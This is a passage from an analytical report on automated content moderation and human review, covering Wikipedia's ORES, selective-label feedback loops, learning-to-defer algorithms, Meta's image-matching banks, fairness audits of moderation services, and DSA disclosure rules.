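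A comparison at the threshold also can't show the harm a biased classifier does by pushing people's edits over it. ORES gives unregistered editors higher scores than their edits deserve, so it flags more of their harmless edits. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) measured this bias over a week in July 2022 in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. Reviewers reverted unregistered editors about 8 times as often as registered ones, but ORES predicted reverts 20 times as often.

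To say whether unregistered editors gained or lost overall, we would need to know how reviewers treated each group before and after the flags arrived. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to make that comparison, but rates of reverting varied too much over time for them to isolate the effect of ORES.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to commercial platforms, because Wikipedia's reviewers choose what to read, have no quota, can see and undo each other's decisions, and can help correct the classifier. When Halfaker's team introduced ORES on Italian Wikipedia, volunteers collected its false positives and sorted them by theme. Within hours they noticed that it was penalising corrections to the verb "ha", which means "has" in Italian, because it treated the word as laughter. The team removed the word from its list of informal terms.

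Contractors who review posts for a platform like Facebook, by contrast, usually have to decide every item in their queue. The queue already determines what they look at, so only the part of the jump that came from flags swaying people's judgement would carry over. If the flags on Wikipedia worked mostly by drawing attention to edits, the study is weaker evidence about deference in a commercial review queue than its large numbers make it seem. The laboratory experiments are better evidence about deference, even though most of their participants were not moderators.

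### After ORES

Wikimedia planned to move the service behind ORES to a newer system, Lift Wing, by the end of September 2023. The old models continued to run there, but Wikimedia's *Migrate Finnish Wikipedias VakauttajaBot to Lift Wing* offered newer models called Revert Risk as more precise alternatives. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) presented a tool that lets editors audit the ORES model for English Wikipedia. The paper notes that such audits are difficult because editors have different priorities and assembling the evidence is technically complex.

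Trokhymovych and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, built a single model that covers 47 languages, compared with 28 for ORES. It predicts whether someone will revert an edit, and relies more than ORES did on what the edit changes in the text. Their most accurate version predicted reverts for unregistered editors 9.5 times as often as for registered ones. The actual ratio was about 8, and ORES was much further from it.

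That version still uses information about the editor. Without it, the ratio fell to 3.1, and the model was about as good as ORES at ranking edits that people later reverted above those they left alone. Including it improved the ranking somewhat, and the researchers preferred the more accurate version. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a vandalism detector for Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, similarly concentrates on the content of edits to reduce bias against newcomers and anonymous users.

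Trokhymovych and colleagues treat the actual ratio of reverts as the standard a fair model should match. But if reviewers overprofile unregistered editors, that ratio includes their bias, and a model that matches it will reproduce the bias. The newer model learns from reverts by people who could see who had made each edit, whereas the volunteers who labelled edits for ORES could not see this.

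## How reviewers' decisions return to the classifier

The people whose reverts trained Wikipedia's newer model chose for themselves which edits to read. On a commercial platform the classifier makes much of that choice, so it shapes the data that its successor will learn from:

1. The classifier scores new posts, and the platform sends some of them to reviewers.
2. A reviewer upholds or rejects each flag.
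3. The platform stores the post with the verdict, which becomes a training label.
4. Engineers train the next version of the classifier on the stored labels.
5. The new version picks the next posts for review.

Meta says that when its reviewers mostly handled user reports, many of their decisions did little to improve its technology. It says its current way of ranking posts for review improves the technology faster. That is plausible, since another decision on an obviously harmless post adds very little when the classifier has already been trained on many like it.

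But reviewers' mistakes become labels too. In the million-post example, when reviewers uphold one wrong flag in ten, 48% of the posts they mark as violations broke no rule. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training because most posts of the same kind get the correct label, but the classifier learns consistent mistakes. If reviewers regularly uphold flags on tweets that swear but attack nobody, the next classifier will give such tweets higher scores, perhaps high enough for automatic removal. If reviewers simply follow the flags, the new labels are copies of the old classifier's output.

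### Content that never gets a label

Most posts that the classifier doesn't send for review get no label. The resulting training data are called selective labels because they include reviewers' decisions only for the posts the classifier sent.

Suppose that 500 of the 3,000 rule-breaking posts in the example use coded language, which the classifier scores as harmless. The Oversight Board considered a post of this kind from Poland. The post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a phrase about curtains that hang themselves, and it encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's automated systems did not detect this meaning.

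Suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes and that users report half of the plainly worded violations the classifier misses but none of the coded ones.

| Rule-breaking posts per day | Plain | Coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then labelled | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Reported by users, then labelled | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Never labelled | 50 | 500 | 550 |

The platform knows of 2,450 violations, and its classifier flagged 2,400 of them, so recall appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%. If the next version also catches the 50 posts that users reported, measured recall rises to 100% and true recall to about 82%. Testing the classifier on labelled posts kept out of its training, as engineers usually do, wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the labelled violations are coded.

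The gap between measured and true recall can also widen unnoticed. If people learn that coded posts stay up and publish another 1,000 a day, the original classifier's true recall falls to 60% while its measured recall stays at 98%.

This makes the loop much better at correcting wrongful flags than missed harmful posts. If the classifier wrongly flags a kind of harmless post, reviewers can reject the flags and the next version can learn from the rejections. But if it fails to flag a kind of harmful post, reviewers don't see those posts and the error goes uncorrected. Reviewers also don't see posts that score above the upper threshold, because the platform removes them without review. A person judges a harmless post removed this way only if its owner appeals and a person handles the appeal.

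### Learning when to ask a person

Learning to defer is the study of models that may pass a case to a person at a cost. Lykouris and Weng trace one branch of it to work from 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed fee. In its simplest form, the model should ask a person if

chance that the model is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking.

If a mistake does $5 worth of harm and a review costs 50 cents, the model should send the case to a reviewer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. Some later work drops the assumption that reviewers are always right. It trains the classifier and the rule for deferring together, and counts both the reviewers' mistakes on deferred cases and the model's mistakes on the rest, so the model can keep cases that reviewers tend to get wrong.

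Most of this work takes the cost of asking as given and assumes that the answer comes at once. Lykouris and Weng argue that moderation differs in three ways:

- **Review capacity is limited.** Each post sent for review makes other posts wait, so asking costs more when the queue is long.
- **Verdicts arrive late.** The algorithm learns nothing from a post until a reviewer reaches it, and the wait depends on how many posts the algorithm has already sent.
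- **The data are selectively sampled.** The algorithm gets no verdict on posts it doesn't send.

Their algorithm sorts posts into types by the features a classifier can detect, and estimates from past verdicts how harmful each type is. It then tries to balance three losses:

- **Classification loss** comes from having too few verdicts to know whether a type is harmful on balance, and so treating the whole type wrongly.
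- **Idiosyncrasy loss** comes from treating a post like the average of its type when it is an exception. More data can't remove this loss. Someone has to look at the post.
- **Delay loss** builds up while posts wait for review, since harmful ones may stay visible and harmless ones may stay down.

More review reduces the first two losses but increases the third. If a post arrives every minute and the only reviewer needs two minutes for each, sending every post to review makes the queue grow without limit, until the reviewer is judging posts that nobody is looking at any more.

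Choosing posts for review only by the immediate benefit of reviewing them can permanently prevent the algorithm from learning about some kinds of content. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The algorithm has information about text but no verdicts on video. Text posts stay in circulation much longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm, and they have already filled the queue when the first videos arrive. Even if the algorithm makes the most generous assumption about the value of reviewing a video, text always comes first. The algorithm therefore never learns that videos are mostly harmful and leaves them all up. In a simulation with about 38,000 videos, reviewers saw none, although ten verdicts would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

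Their solution is a second queue for posts that are worth reviewing mainly for the label the review produces. A post can enter if the algorithm can't yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on balance. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, so it can't take up all their time.

The square-root guarantee still roughly holds with this queue. If posts circulated four times as long, the algorithm's extra loss would about double, compared with a benchmark that already knows how harmful each type of post is. Having to learn from verdicts adds a further loss, but its average shrinks towards zero over time. The paper also proves that no fixed rule in a broad class can improve on square-root growth.

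However, the second queue would not necessarily find the coded posts. If the classifier can't distinguish the Polish post from ordinary pictures of curtains, both belong to the same type. After enough verdicts on ordinary curtains, the algorithm would correctly estimate with high confidence that the type is harmless on average, and would stop selecting such posts for labelling. The guarantee also doesn't cover wrong labels, since the proof assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

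### Language models and busy experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to large language models. The system receives a model's answer with a confidence level, and either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. Without retraining the model, the system has to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level, and it can learn this only from the questions it defers, after an expert has answered them.

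The system can again trust the model too soon. If a few lucky answers make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no more verdicts to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. With no verdicts at a given level, the system treats the model as always wrong there. It defers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the extra waiting from that review. In the worst case, the total cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the cost per question shrinks.

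The researchers tested the method in simulations based on two small language models' answers to mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions, where the better model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A system that treated the share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the researchers' best version. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, that system worked about as well as their standard method.

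These results support checking a model's confidence against human verdicts before relying on it, as TikTok would need to do when it accepts its model's most confident labels. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in moderation, because the simulated experts were always right and every question had a known answer.

### One wrong entry in a bank

A mistaken decision to store an image in a matching bank applies directly to every copy of that image, whereas one wrong label among the millions used to train a classifier usually has little effect.

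The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how this went wrong at Meta. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of Colombia's national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, when the cartoon had three views and no user reports, Meta's system matched it with an image in a bank meant for criminal organisations and removed it.

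The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule, on incitement to violence, and later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Across all copies of the cartoon, 210 of 215 appeals succeeded. In each of the 210, Meta decided that the cartoon broke no rule but restored only that user's post. None of these decisions fed back into the system, although the original decision to ban the image had.

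The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the company had not reviewed the image a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties. It would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals are only a minimum for the number of posts it wrongly took down.

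An error might also spread beyond one company. In a comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta also takes part in a hash database that several companies share. CDT thought the cartoon was probably in an in-house bank, but it couldn't tell whether Meta kept that bank separate from the shared database.

Banks can have gaps as well as wrong entries. Meta added a sexualised deepfake of an American public figure to its bank after seeing media reports about it. It did not add one resembling an Indian public figure, which had received no such coverage, until the Oversight Board asked. Private individuals are even less likely to get press attention, so a bank that depends on media reports will miss most deepfakes of them.

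### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to review a random sample of unflagged posts. In the million-post example, reviewing 10,000 a day would require 25 reviewers in addition to the 56 who handle flags. They would find about six violations a day, five of them coded. After 30 days they would have about 184 violations, enough to estimate the classifier's true recall at between roughly 78% and 82%. About 150 of these would be coded posts that could be used for training, which previously had none.

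Reviewers would have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly marked one harmless post in a thousand as a violation, they would add ten false violations a day to the six real ones. Checking those 16 posts a second time would take little work, and without that check the estimate would be far too high.

The bigger drawback is that those 25 people aren't reviewing the highest-scoring posts. Based on figures from the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, a reviewer who spends an hour on random tweets instead of the highest-scoring ones finds about four fewer hateful tweets. But the audit could measure what classifiers miss only because it used representative samples.

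Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed part of the staff for labelling, because it can waste capacity when the number of incoming posts changes. Their second queue takes less reviewer time, but random sampling does not rely on the categories the classifier already recognises. A platform could reasonably use both.

The usual remedy for wrong labels is an independent second review. Suppose a second person rechecked every upheld flag in the example, with the same error rates and without knowing the first verdict. If the platform accepted a violation label only when both reviewers agreed, false labels would fall from 1,994 to 199 a day, or from 48% of violation labels to 9%. The platform would also lose 216 correct labels a day. The extra 4,154 daily reviews would take about ten more people, or somewhat more if the platform mixed in rejected flags so that the second reviewer couldn't guess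 the first verdict.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered the kind of bank that held the cartoon, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Banks can also show guidance to people reviewing a stored image, which makes a later review less independent.

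Removing a bad entry should take less work, because one correct decision stops all further matches. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams used and more were expected to adopt. It pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that someone can review the entry again. Staff can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies. For some established banks, teams removed heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. Meta did not commit to one deadline for all banks, and it declined to publish their error rates, arguing that later steps may correct a bank's mistakes.

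If an image does break the rules, pausing its entry leaves copies up during the second review. People who want such an image back could try to trigger a pause by appealing together, which is presumably why Meta also looks at the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals. A pause also doesn't restore posts the system has already removed, so the platform has to restore them separately.

Appeals won't expose every bad entry, because someone who doesn't notice that a 16-month-old comment has disappeared won't appeal. To catch those errors, a platform would have to recheck entries that nobody has challenged, and it would make sense to start with the ones that match the most posts.

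## Whether errors fall unequally on languages and groups

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts by group A and 4% by group B. If reviewers uphold one in ten of these flags for both groups, the platform removes 200 of every 100,000 harmless posts by A and 400 by B. Review prevents most of the wrongful removals, but B's harmless posts are still twice as likely to be removed. Review narrows this relative gap only if reviewers correct a larger share of the wrong flags on B's posts than on A's.

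| Wrong flags that reviewers uphold | A's harmless posts removed, per 100,000 | B's harmless posts removed, per 100,000 | B's rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, all flagged posts removed | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 times |
| 10% for both groups | 200 | 400 | 2 times |
| 10% for A, 5% for B | 200 | 200 | Equal |
| 10% for A, 20% for B | 200 | 800 | 4 times |

The last row describes a realistic danger. A platform whose classifier struggles with B's language may also have too few reviewers who read it, as X did for Arabic in 2023. The problem would not be obvious inside the company, because its reviewers would still reverse 80% of the wrong flags on B's posts.

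Reviewers can do even less about unequal recall. If the classifier flags 80% of the abuse in A's language and 50% in B's, even perfect reviewers would remove only those shares, because they never see the rest.

Review can narrow, preserve or widen a gap between groups. On Wikipedia, flags narrowed the gap in reverts between registered and unregistered editors but widened it between registered editors with and without a profile page.

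### Fairness measures that conflict

Researchers use several tests of equal treatment, and a classifier can pass one while failing another. Equalised odds requires the same recall and false positive rate in every group. Equal precision requires flags to be right equally often in every group. A counterfactual test swaps only the word for a group in a sentence, for example replacing "Christian" with "Muslim", and checks whether the classifier's score changes.

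Equalised odds and equal precision conflict whenever groups break the rules at different rates, because

right flags ÷ wrong flags = (rule-breaking posts ÷ harmless posts) × (recall ÷ false positive rate).

Suppose groups A and B each write 100,000 posts a day, of which 300 of A's and 1,000 of B's break the rules. The classifier flags 80% of violations and 2% of harmless posts in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But about 11% of its flags on A's posts are correct, compared with 29% on B's. Lowering B's precision to 11% without changing recall would mean flagging 6.7% of B's harmless posts instead of 2%, which would not be fairer to B.

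Comparing how often the classifier flags each group's posts is also misleading here. The classifier flags 2.2% of A's posts and 2.8% of B's, although a harmless post is equally likely to be flagged in either group.

The right measure depends on whose interests are at stake. The false positive rate matters most to people whose harmless posts might be removed, and recall matters most to the targets of abuse. These interests can conflict within one group. A platform could wrongly flag fewer of B's posts by raising the threshold for B, but it would then miss more of B's posts that break the rules. If those posts mostly attack other members of B, people in the group could speak more freely but would be less protected from abuse.

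Audits differ in whether they group posts by who wrote them or by whom they mention. A classifier that flags too many posts about Jewish people may be silencing Jewish users, or people of any background who are condemning antisemitism.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five text moderation services that other websites can use. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run four of them, and Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the fifth, Perspective. A website sends in a comment, gets back scores for categories such as hate or toxicity, and decides how to use them.

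Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent the services about five million queries, all in English, based on four collections of comments that people had already labelled. They compared results for eight groups that the comments mentioned or targeted.

All the services had trouble with hate that avoids slurs and obvious insults. In one collection of mostly machine-written examples, they missed 33% to 75% of the hateful sentences. In a collection of blunter posts, they wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless ones. Google's service had the worst result for a single group, flagging 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people when only 200 were toxic.

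Many of these errors come from words that name a group. In the blunter collection, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences they found with neutral words for minorities were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on data like this can perform better on it by treating the words themselves as signs of hate. It will then flag people who use the words innocently and miss attacks that don't use them. In the counterfactual test, the word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latin American and Asian people often had little effect or lowered the score, and several services were more likely to miss hate against those groups.

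Which service looked fairest sometimes depended on the test. Amazon's service was one of the two most accurate overall, but it showed the strongest bias in the counterfactual test, against words for Muslims and Jews. Google's service had very high false positive rates for some groups, yet swapping in words for Muslims changed its scores less than the researchers expected. They suggest that other words in the sentences, such as "Islam", may have triggered the flags.

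Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses. Plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group made up between 22% and 53% of the wrong flags, depending on the service. A reviewer should be able to clear most of these quickly. Slurs that members of a group have reclaimed made up as much as 10% of the wrong flags. These are harder to judge because the reviewer may need to know who is speaking and to whom. Review may therefore narrow the classifier's gap for neutral mentions of a group but leave it about as large for reclaimed slurs.

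The audit is strong evidence that these classifiers treated groups differently, but error rates on a real platform could be quite different. Half the comments in each collection were hateful or toxic, and a website can choose its own threshold. Thresholds seem to be part of the problem, since the services were generally better at ranking comments than at sorting them into harmful and harmless. The providers may also have changed their models since 2024.

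### Two classifiers for TikTok videos

An audit can miss a real gap because it has too little data. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt MTikGuard, a published classifier designed to detect TikTok videos that are unsafe for children. MTikGuard is an academic system, not TikTok's own, and combines video frames with text from speech and on-screen captions. They tested it on 790 clips.

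| Language of the clip | Clips | Safe clips | Safe clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 (9.9%) |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 (8.7%) |
| Not detected | 74 | 12 | 2 (16.7%) |

The false positive rate was about 8 percentage points higher for clips with no detected language than for English ones, but that difference comes from two videos. Subasi and Chudziak calculate that a test on so few clips had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For an 80% chance, the classifier would have had to flag nearly half of the safe clips with no detected language. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the classifier's decisions are fair to that group.

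The researchers then looked at earlier stages, where they could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads at most 64 word pieces, the fragments into which a language model splits text, and discards the rest. It kept 57% of the text from a typical Vietnamese clip, compared with 76% from an English one. The difference was only just statistically significant.

Subasi and Chudziak attribute this to the way the software splits words, since Vietnamese needed 6.9% more pieces per character. That difference seems too small to be the whole explanation, because on its own it would reduce a share of 76% only to about 71%. The Vietnamese clips may also have contained more text, although the test for that was inconclusive.

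They could also predict a clip's language from the classifier's internal representation of the clip's text, but not from its representation of the video. This is hardly surprising, because the text is in that language, and it doesn't show that the classifier uses the information unfairly.

The 64-piece limit is a better possibility to investigate. An engineer could easily raise it and retrain the classifier to see whether its decisions change. Subasi and Chudziak did not do this, so we don't know whether losing more text leads to more wrong flags, more misses or neither.

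Chen and colleagues report results by language for one rule in TikTok's own labelling system, which covers sexually suggestive videos. Among the five largest language groups, the model performed worst in one where it wrongly marked 13.2% of harmless videos as violations, compared with 8.6% overall. They warn that a model may mistake regional dress or slang for a violation.

The test set contained 778 harmless videos. If a fifth of them were in the weakest group, the gap amounts to about seven videos. Chance could explain much of the difference, because the gap is so small and the researchers picked out that group for having the worst results of the five.

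These are also errors by the model alone, which has only one of up to three votes on subjective rules like this one. Suppose each person wrongly marks 10% of harmless videos, independently of the model and of each other. A wrong label from the model would then become the final decision 19% of the time, and a right one would be outvoted 1% of the time. The final false positive rates would be about 3.4% in the weakest group and 2.5% overall, so the ratio between them would fall from 1.5 to 1.3, partly because people would wrongly mark some videos that the model got right.

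A consistent bias in these labels could still affect users through the classifiers trained on them. TikTok's engineers say they choose worked examples from all the regions the platform serves. They also say a broader fairness audit must come before they let the model decide more cases without human review.

### Whose judgement the labels contain

Reviewers can't be relied on to correct a classifier's bias if they share it. Hartmann and colleagues cite early research by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of what they called White-aligned English. If labellers misread a dialect, reviewers who don't understand it any better will uphold the resulting flags. Narrow data can add to the problem. In one early collection of hateful tweets, a single author accounted for 70% of the sexist tweets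 and 90% of the racist ones.

Some errors come from misreading a dialect, but people also disagree about posts they fully understand. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) studied this disagreement using judgements from 16,221 American crowdworkers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five people rated how toxic each comment was and said whether it should be removed.

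After adjusting for respondents' other characteristics, the researchers estimated that women would remove 33% of comments and men 30%. Asian respondents would remove 39%, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than White respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents would remove 33% and other respondents 31%.

To see how such differences could affect users, Chen and Lee simulated moderation by teams with different members:

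1. They drew a team of 20 from the respondents, with a chosen share from each group.
2. For each comment that someone on the team had rated, they picked one of those members at random and followed that person's judgement on removal.
3. They calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group of users the removals had eliminated.
4. They repeated this 2,000 times for each kind of team.

As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the American population still protected some groups less than others. Across that team and three others based on surveys of moderators and non-moderators, the reduction for Black users was 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group. The reduction for LGB users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users did as well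 as others only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team.

Majority voting did not solve the problem, because it can consistently overrule a minority. When five moderators judged each comment and the majority decided, LGB users remained less protected until about 70% of moderators were LGB, and Black users remained less protected than White users until about 60% were Black.

Part of the effect may come from the method. Each comment had only about five raters, so the person who decides to remove it may also be the only member of their group whose toxicity rating counts. That would make teams look better at protecting people like themselves. The simulations with votes gave similar results and are less open to this objection, because they used estimates of how moderators would have judged comments they had not rated.

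A bigger limitation is that the respondents gave their own opinions, whereas professional reviewers apply written rules. Those rules should reduce the influence of reviewers' backgrounds, although it can still be large when the rules are vague. The study also measures only the benefits of removal, so by its measure a team that deleted everything would fully protect every group.

People can also fail to see the harm in silencing others. Chen and Lee cite a 2024 study that found both algorithms and users were disproportionately likely to mark posts about personal experiences of racism as toxic, so having a typical person review the classifier's flags might not correct these errors.

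Experimental evidence on how AI advice affects reviewers' own biases is limited. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half saw suggestions presented as coming from an AI, which the researchers had in fact prepared from the judgements of real moderators. Without suggestions, participants showed five biases in favour of the merchant, the more powerful side. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but introduced one and amplified another. Because the advice came from careful human work, the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to good advice labelled as AI than of what a biased classifier would do.

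### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

In May 2021, as fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas, civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and allowing antisemitism and incitement to spread. The Oversight Board called for an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR's review (2022) covered the whole moderation pipeline, unlike the audits of classifiers. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, studied internal data on decisions by software and reviewers, and examined individual cases.

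It concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that more rule-breaking content in Hebrew had stayed up. Wrongful removals in Hebrew and missed violations in Arabic also occurred. BSR found no sign that Meta intended to favour either side, but it identified several points at which the pipeline could treat Arabic speakers worse:

- **Detection:** Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software picked out far more Arabic posts. The Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for others.
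- **Routing:** Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its reviewers were likely to understand both the words and the context.
- **Staffing:** On peak days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.
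- **Training:** Reviewers who misunderstood a dialect probably passed their mistakes on to the Arabic classifiers through the training labels.
- **Penalties:** A wrongful removal could add a strike to a user's account and reduce the reach of later posts. The strike stayed unless the user appealed successfully.

If BSR is right about detection and routing, Palestinian users were like group B in the last row of the table, with more wrong flags and reviewers less able to correct them. BSR presented detection and routing as possible causes for Meta to investigate, not as measured effects. A report in Israel Hayom (2021), based on leaked company documents, had already described both Facebook's automated systems and its moderators as having difficulty with Arabic dialects.

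One error came from a list of blocked hashtags, not from dialect. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to the blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, even though users were also writing it in posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Some of the unequal treatment came from the rules themselves. Meta restricted praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, including praise of their work in government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break the rule with the kind of political comment that Israelis were free to make about their own government. According to internal documents quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta's policies also required reviewers to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim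 shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". An audit that only checked whether reviewers followed the rules would miss both disparities.

BSR's comparison is limited because Meta had no figures for how often posts in each language broke the rules in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so BSR couldn't say what removal rates to expect. Wrongful removals per user also differ from a false positive rate, because they rise when people post more often, even if each harmless post is no more likely to be removed. The review is good evidence that the pipeline had unequal safeguards, but it doesn't show how much more likely a harmless Arabic post was to be removed.

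### What Meta has changed

By the time Meta responded to the review in September 2022, it had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. It had also begun to require its own experts to approve contractors' suggestions before adding them to a list of blocked words. In its next update, Meta (2023) said it had concluded from two years of data that sending posts to reviewers by dialect would make decisions on severe Arabic content more precise. It also planned to add software that recognises Arabic dialects.

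Meta (2024) reported that it had improved the routing of Arabic posts and added moderation resources for Hebrew after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In a joint letter signed on October 30, twelve civil society organisations complained that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and failed to deal adequately with hostile speech in Hebrew (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024).

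The following month, Meta launched a system that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to reviewers likely to understand it. This addresses one of the most plausible causes BSR identified. In the two-group example, it should lower the share of wrong flags on B's posts that reviewers uphold, but it won't help with posts that software removes without review. It may work least well in a crisis. If cases again rose tenfold, reviewers who knew the right dialect would soon have more posts than they could read, and Meta would have to let the posts wait or send them to someone else.

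In its final update, Meta (2025) said it expected the new routing to reduce errors, but it gave no error rates from before or after the change. It counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Citing limited resources and other priorities, it dropped a recommendation to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic content. BSR had recommended this because Meta could not say whether antisemitic content had increased during the 2021 crisis.

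It is also unclear how well Meta can compare its enforcement accuracy in the two languages. Documents quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre show that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for enforcement in Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

### Why few audits reach reviewers' decisions

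Anyone who can pay for the queries can test a commercial classifier, as Hartmann and colleagues did. Testing reviewers requires their verdicts, the posts they judged and an independent way to decide which verdicts were wrong. Platforms hold the verdicts and posts, but deciding which verdicts were wrong is difficult because careful people often disagree. BSR had access to internal data because Meta had hired it, but BSR considered the data too unreliable to publish in detail.

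Auditors also need to know which group each post belongs to. Software can usually detect a language, though it failed on 74 of the 790 TikTok clips. Race, religion and sexuality are much harder to determine, because platforms often don't record them and guessing them creates errors and privacy risks. Meta tested a way to measure whether its products worked differently across races and ethnicities, and in 2024 it was still looking for a method that balanced accuracy with privacy.

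When human review works well, wrongful removals become rare, which makes the remaining gap between groups harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false positive rates of 2% and 4%, an auditor needs about 1,100 harmless posts from each group. If reviewers reduce those rates to 0.2% and 0.4%, the auditor needs about 11,700 from each group, and someone has to confirm that each post is harmless.

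Testing the reviewers directly with planted errors is much easier. About 200 errors from each group would be enough to distinguish a 10% uphold rate from a 20% one, and the total would be no more than one reviewer's daily workload. An outside auditor can't do this without the platform's cooperation.

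## What platforms disclose about flags and reviews

Outsiders who can't test reviewers themselves have to rely on what platforms publish, and different people need different things from it.

A user whose post has been removed needs to know why, and whether a person reviewed it. If no one did, explaining that the post was a joke or a quotation may be enough to win an appeal, but the user needs a better argument if a reviewer has already considered that context.

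Researchers need error rates for each language and each stage of the pipeline, because the overall error rate may not show where the errors arise. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts and reviewers uphold a tenth of those flags, the platform removes 0.2% of harmless posts. It removes the same share if the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% and reviewers uphold half. The platform needs a better classifier in the first case and better reviewing in the second.

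To check a claim that human review protects users, a regulator needs to know how many wrong flags reviewers reject, and so whether review changes outcomes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA creates several duties to disclose:

- **Statements of reasons (Article 17).** A platform that restricts a post or account must tell the user what it has done, which facts and which rule it relied on, why the content breaks the rule, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.
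- **The public database (Article 24).** Online platforms must send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a database run by the European Commission. It listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*.
- **Reports (Articles 15 and 42).** Platforms must publish regular totals, along with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automation. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU must give the accuracy indicators for each official language.

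Since July 2025, the reports have had to follow a common template, in which platforms give the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals and explain the method behind each figure. But the law doesn't define accuracy, as three Meta employees point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). One platform might have people re-examine a random sample of removals. Another might count every decision as correct unless it was overturned on appeal, and could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

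These indicators cover only what software removes. A platform can supply all of them without revealing how often its reviewers are wrong.

### The two automation fields

Each statement in the database has two fields about automation. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Readers should be able to use these fields to tell whether a post that software found was removed by software or by a person.

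The fields leave out most of what someone would need to know to judge the review:

- the classifier's score and the platform's threshold
- how long the reviewer spent on the post
- whether the reviewer could see the flag or the score
- whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the classifier

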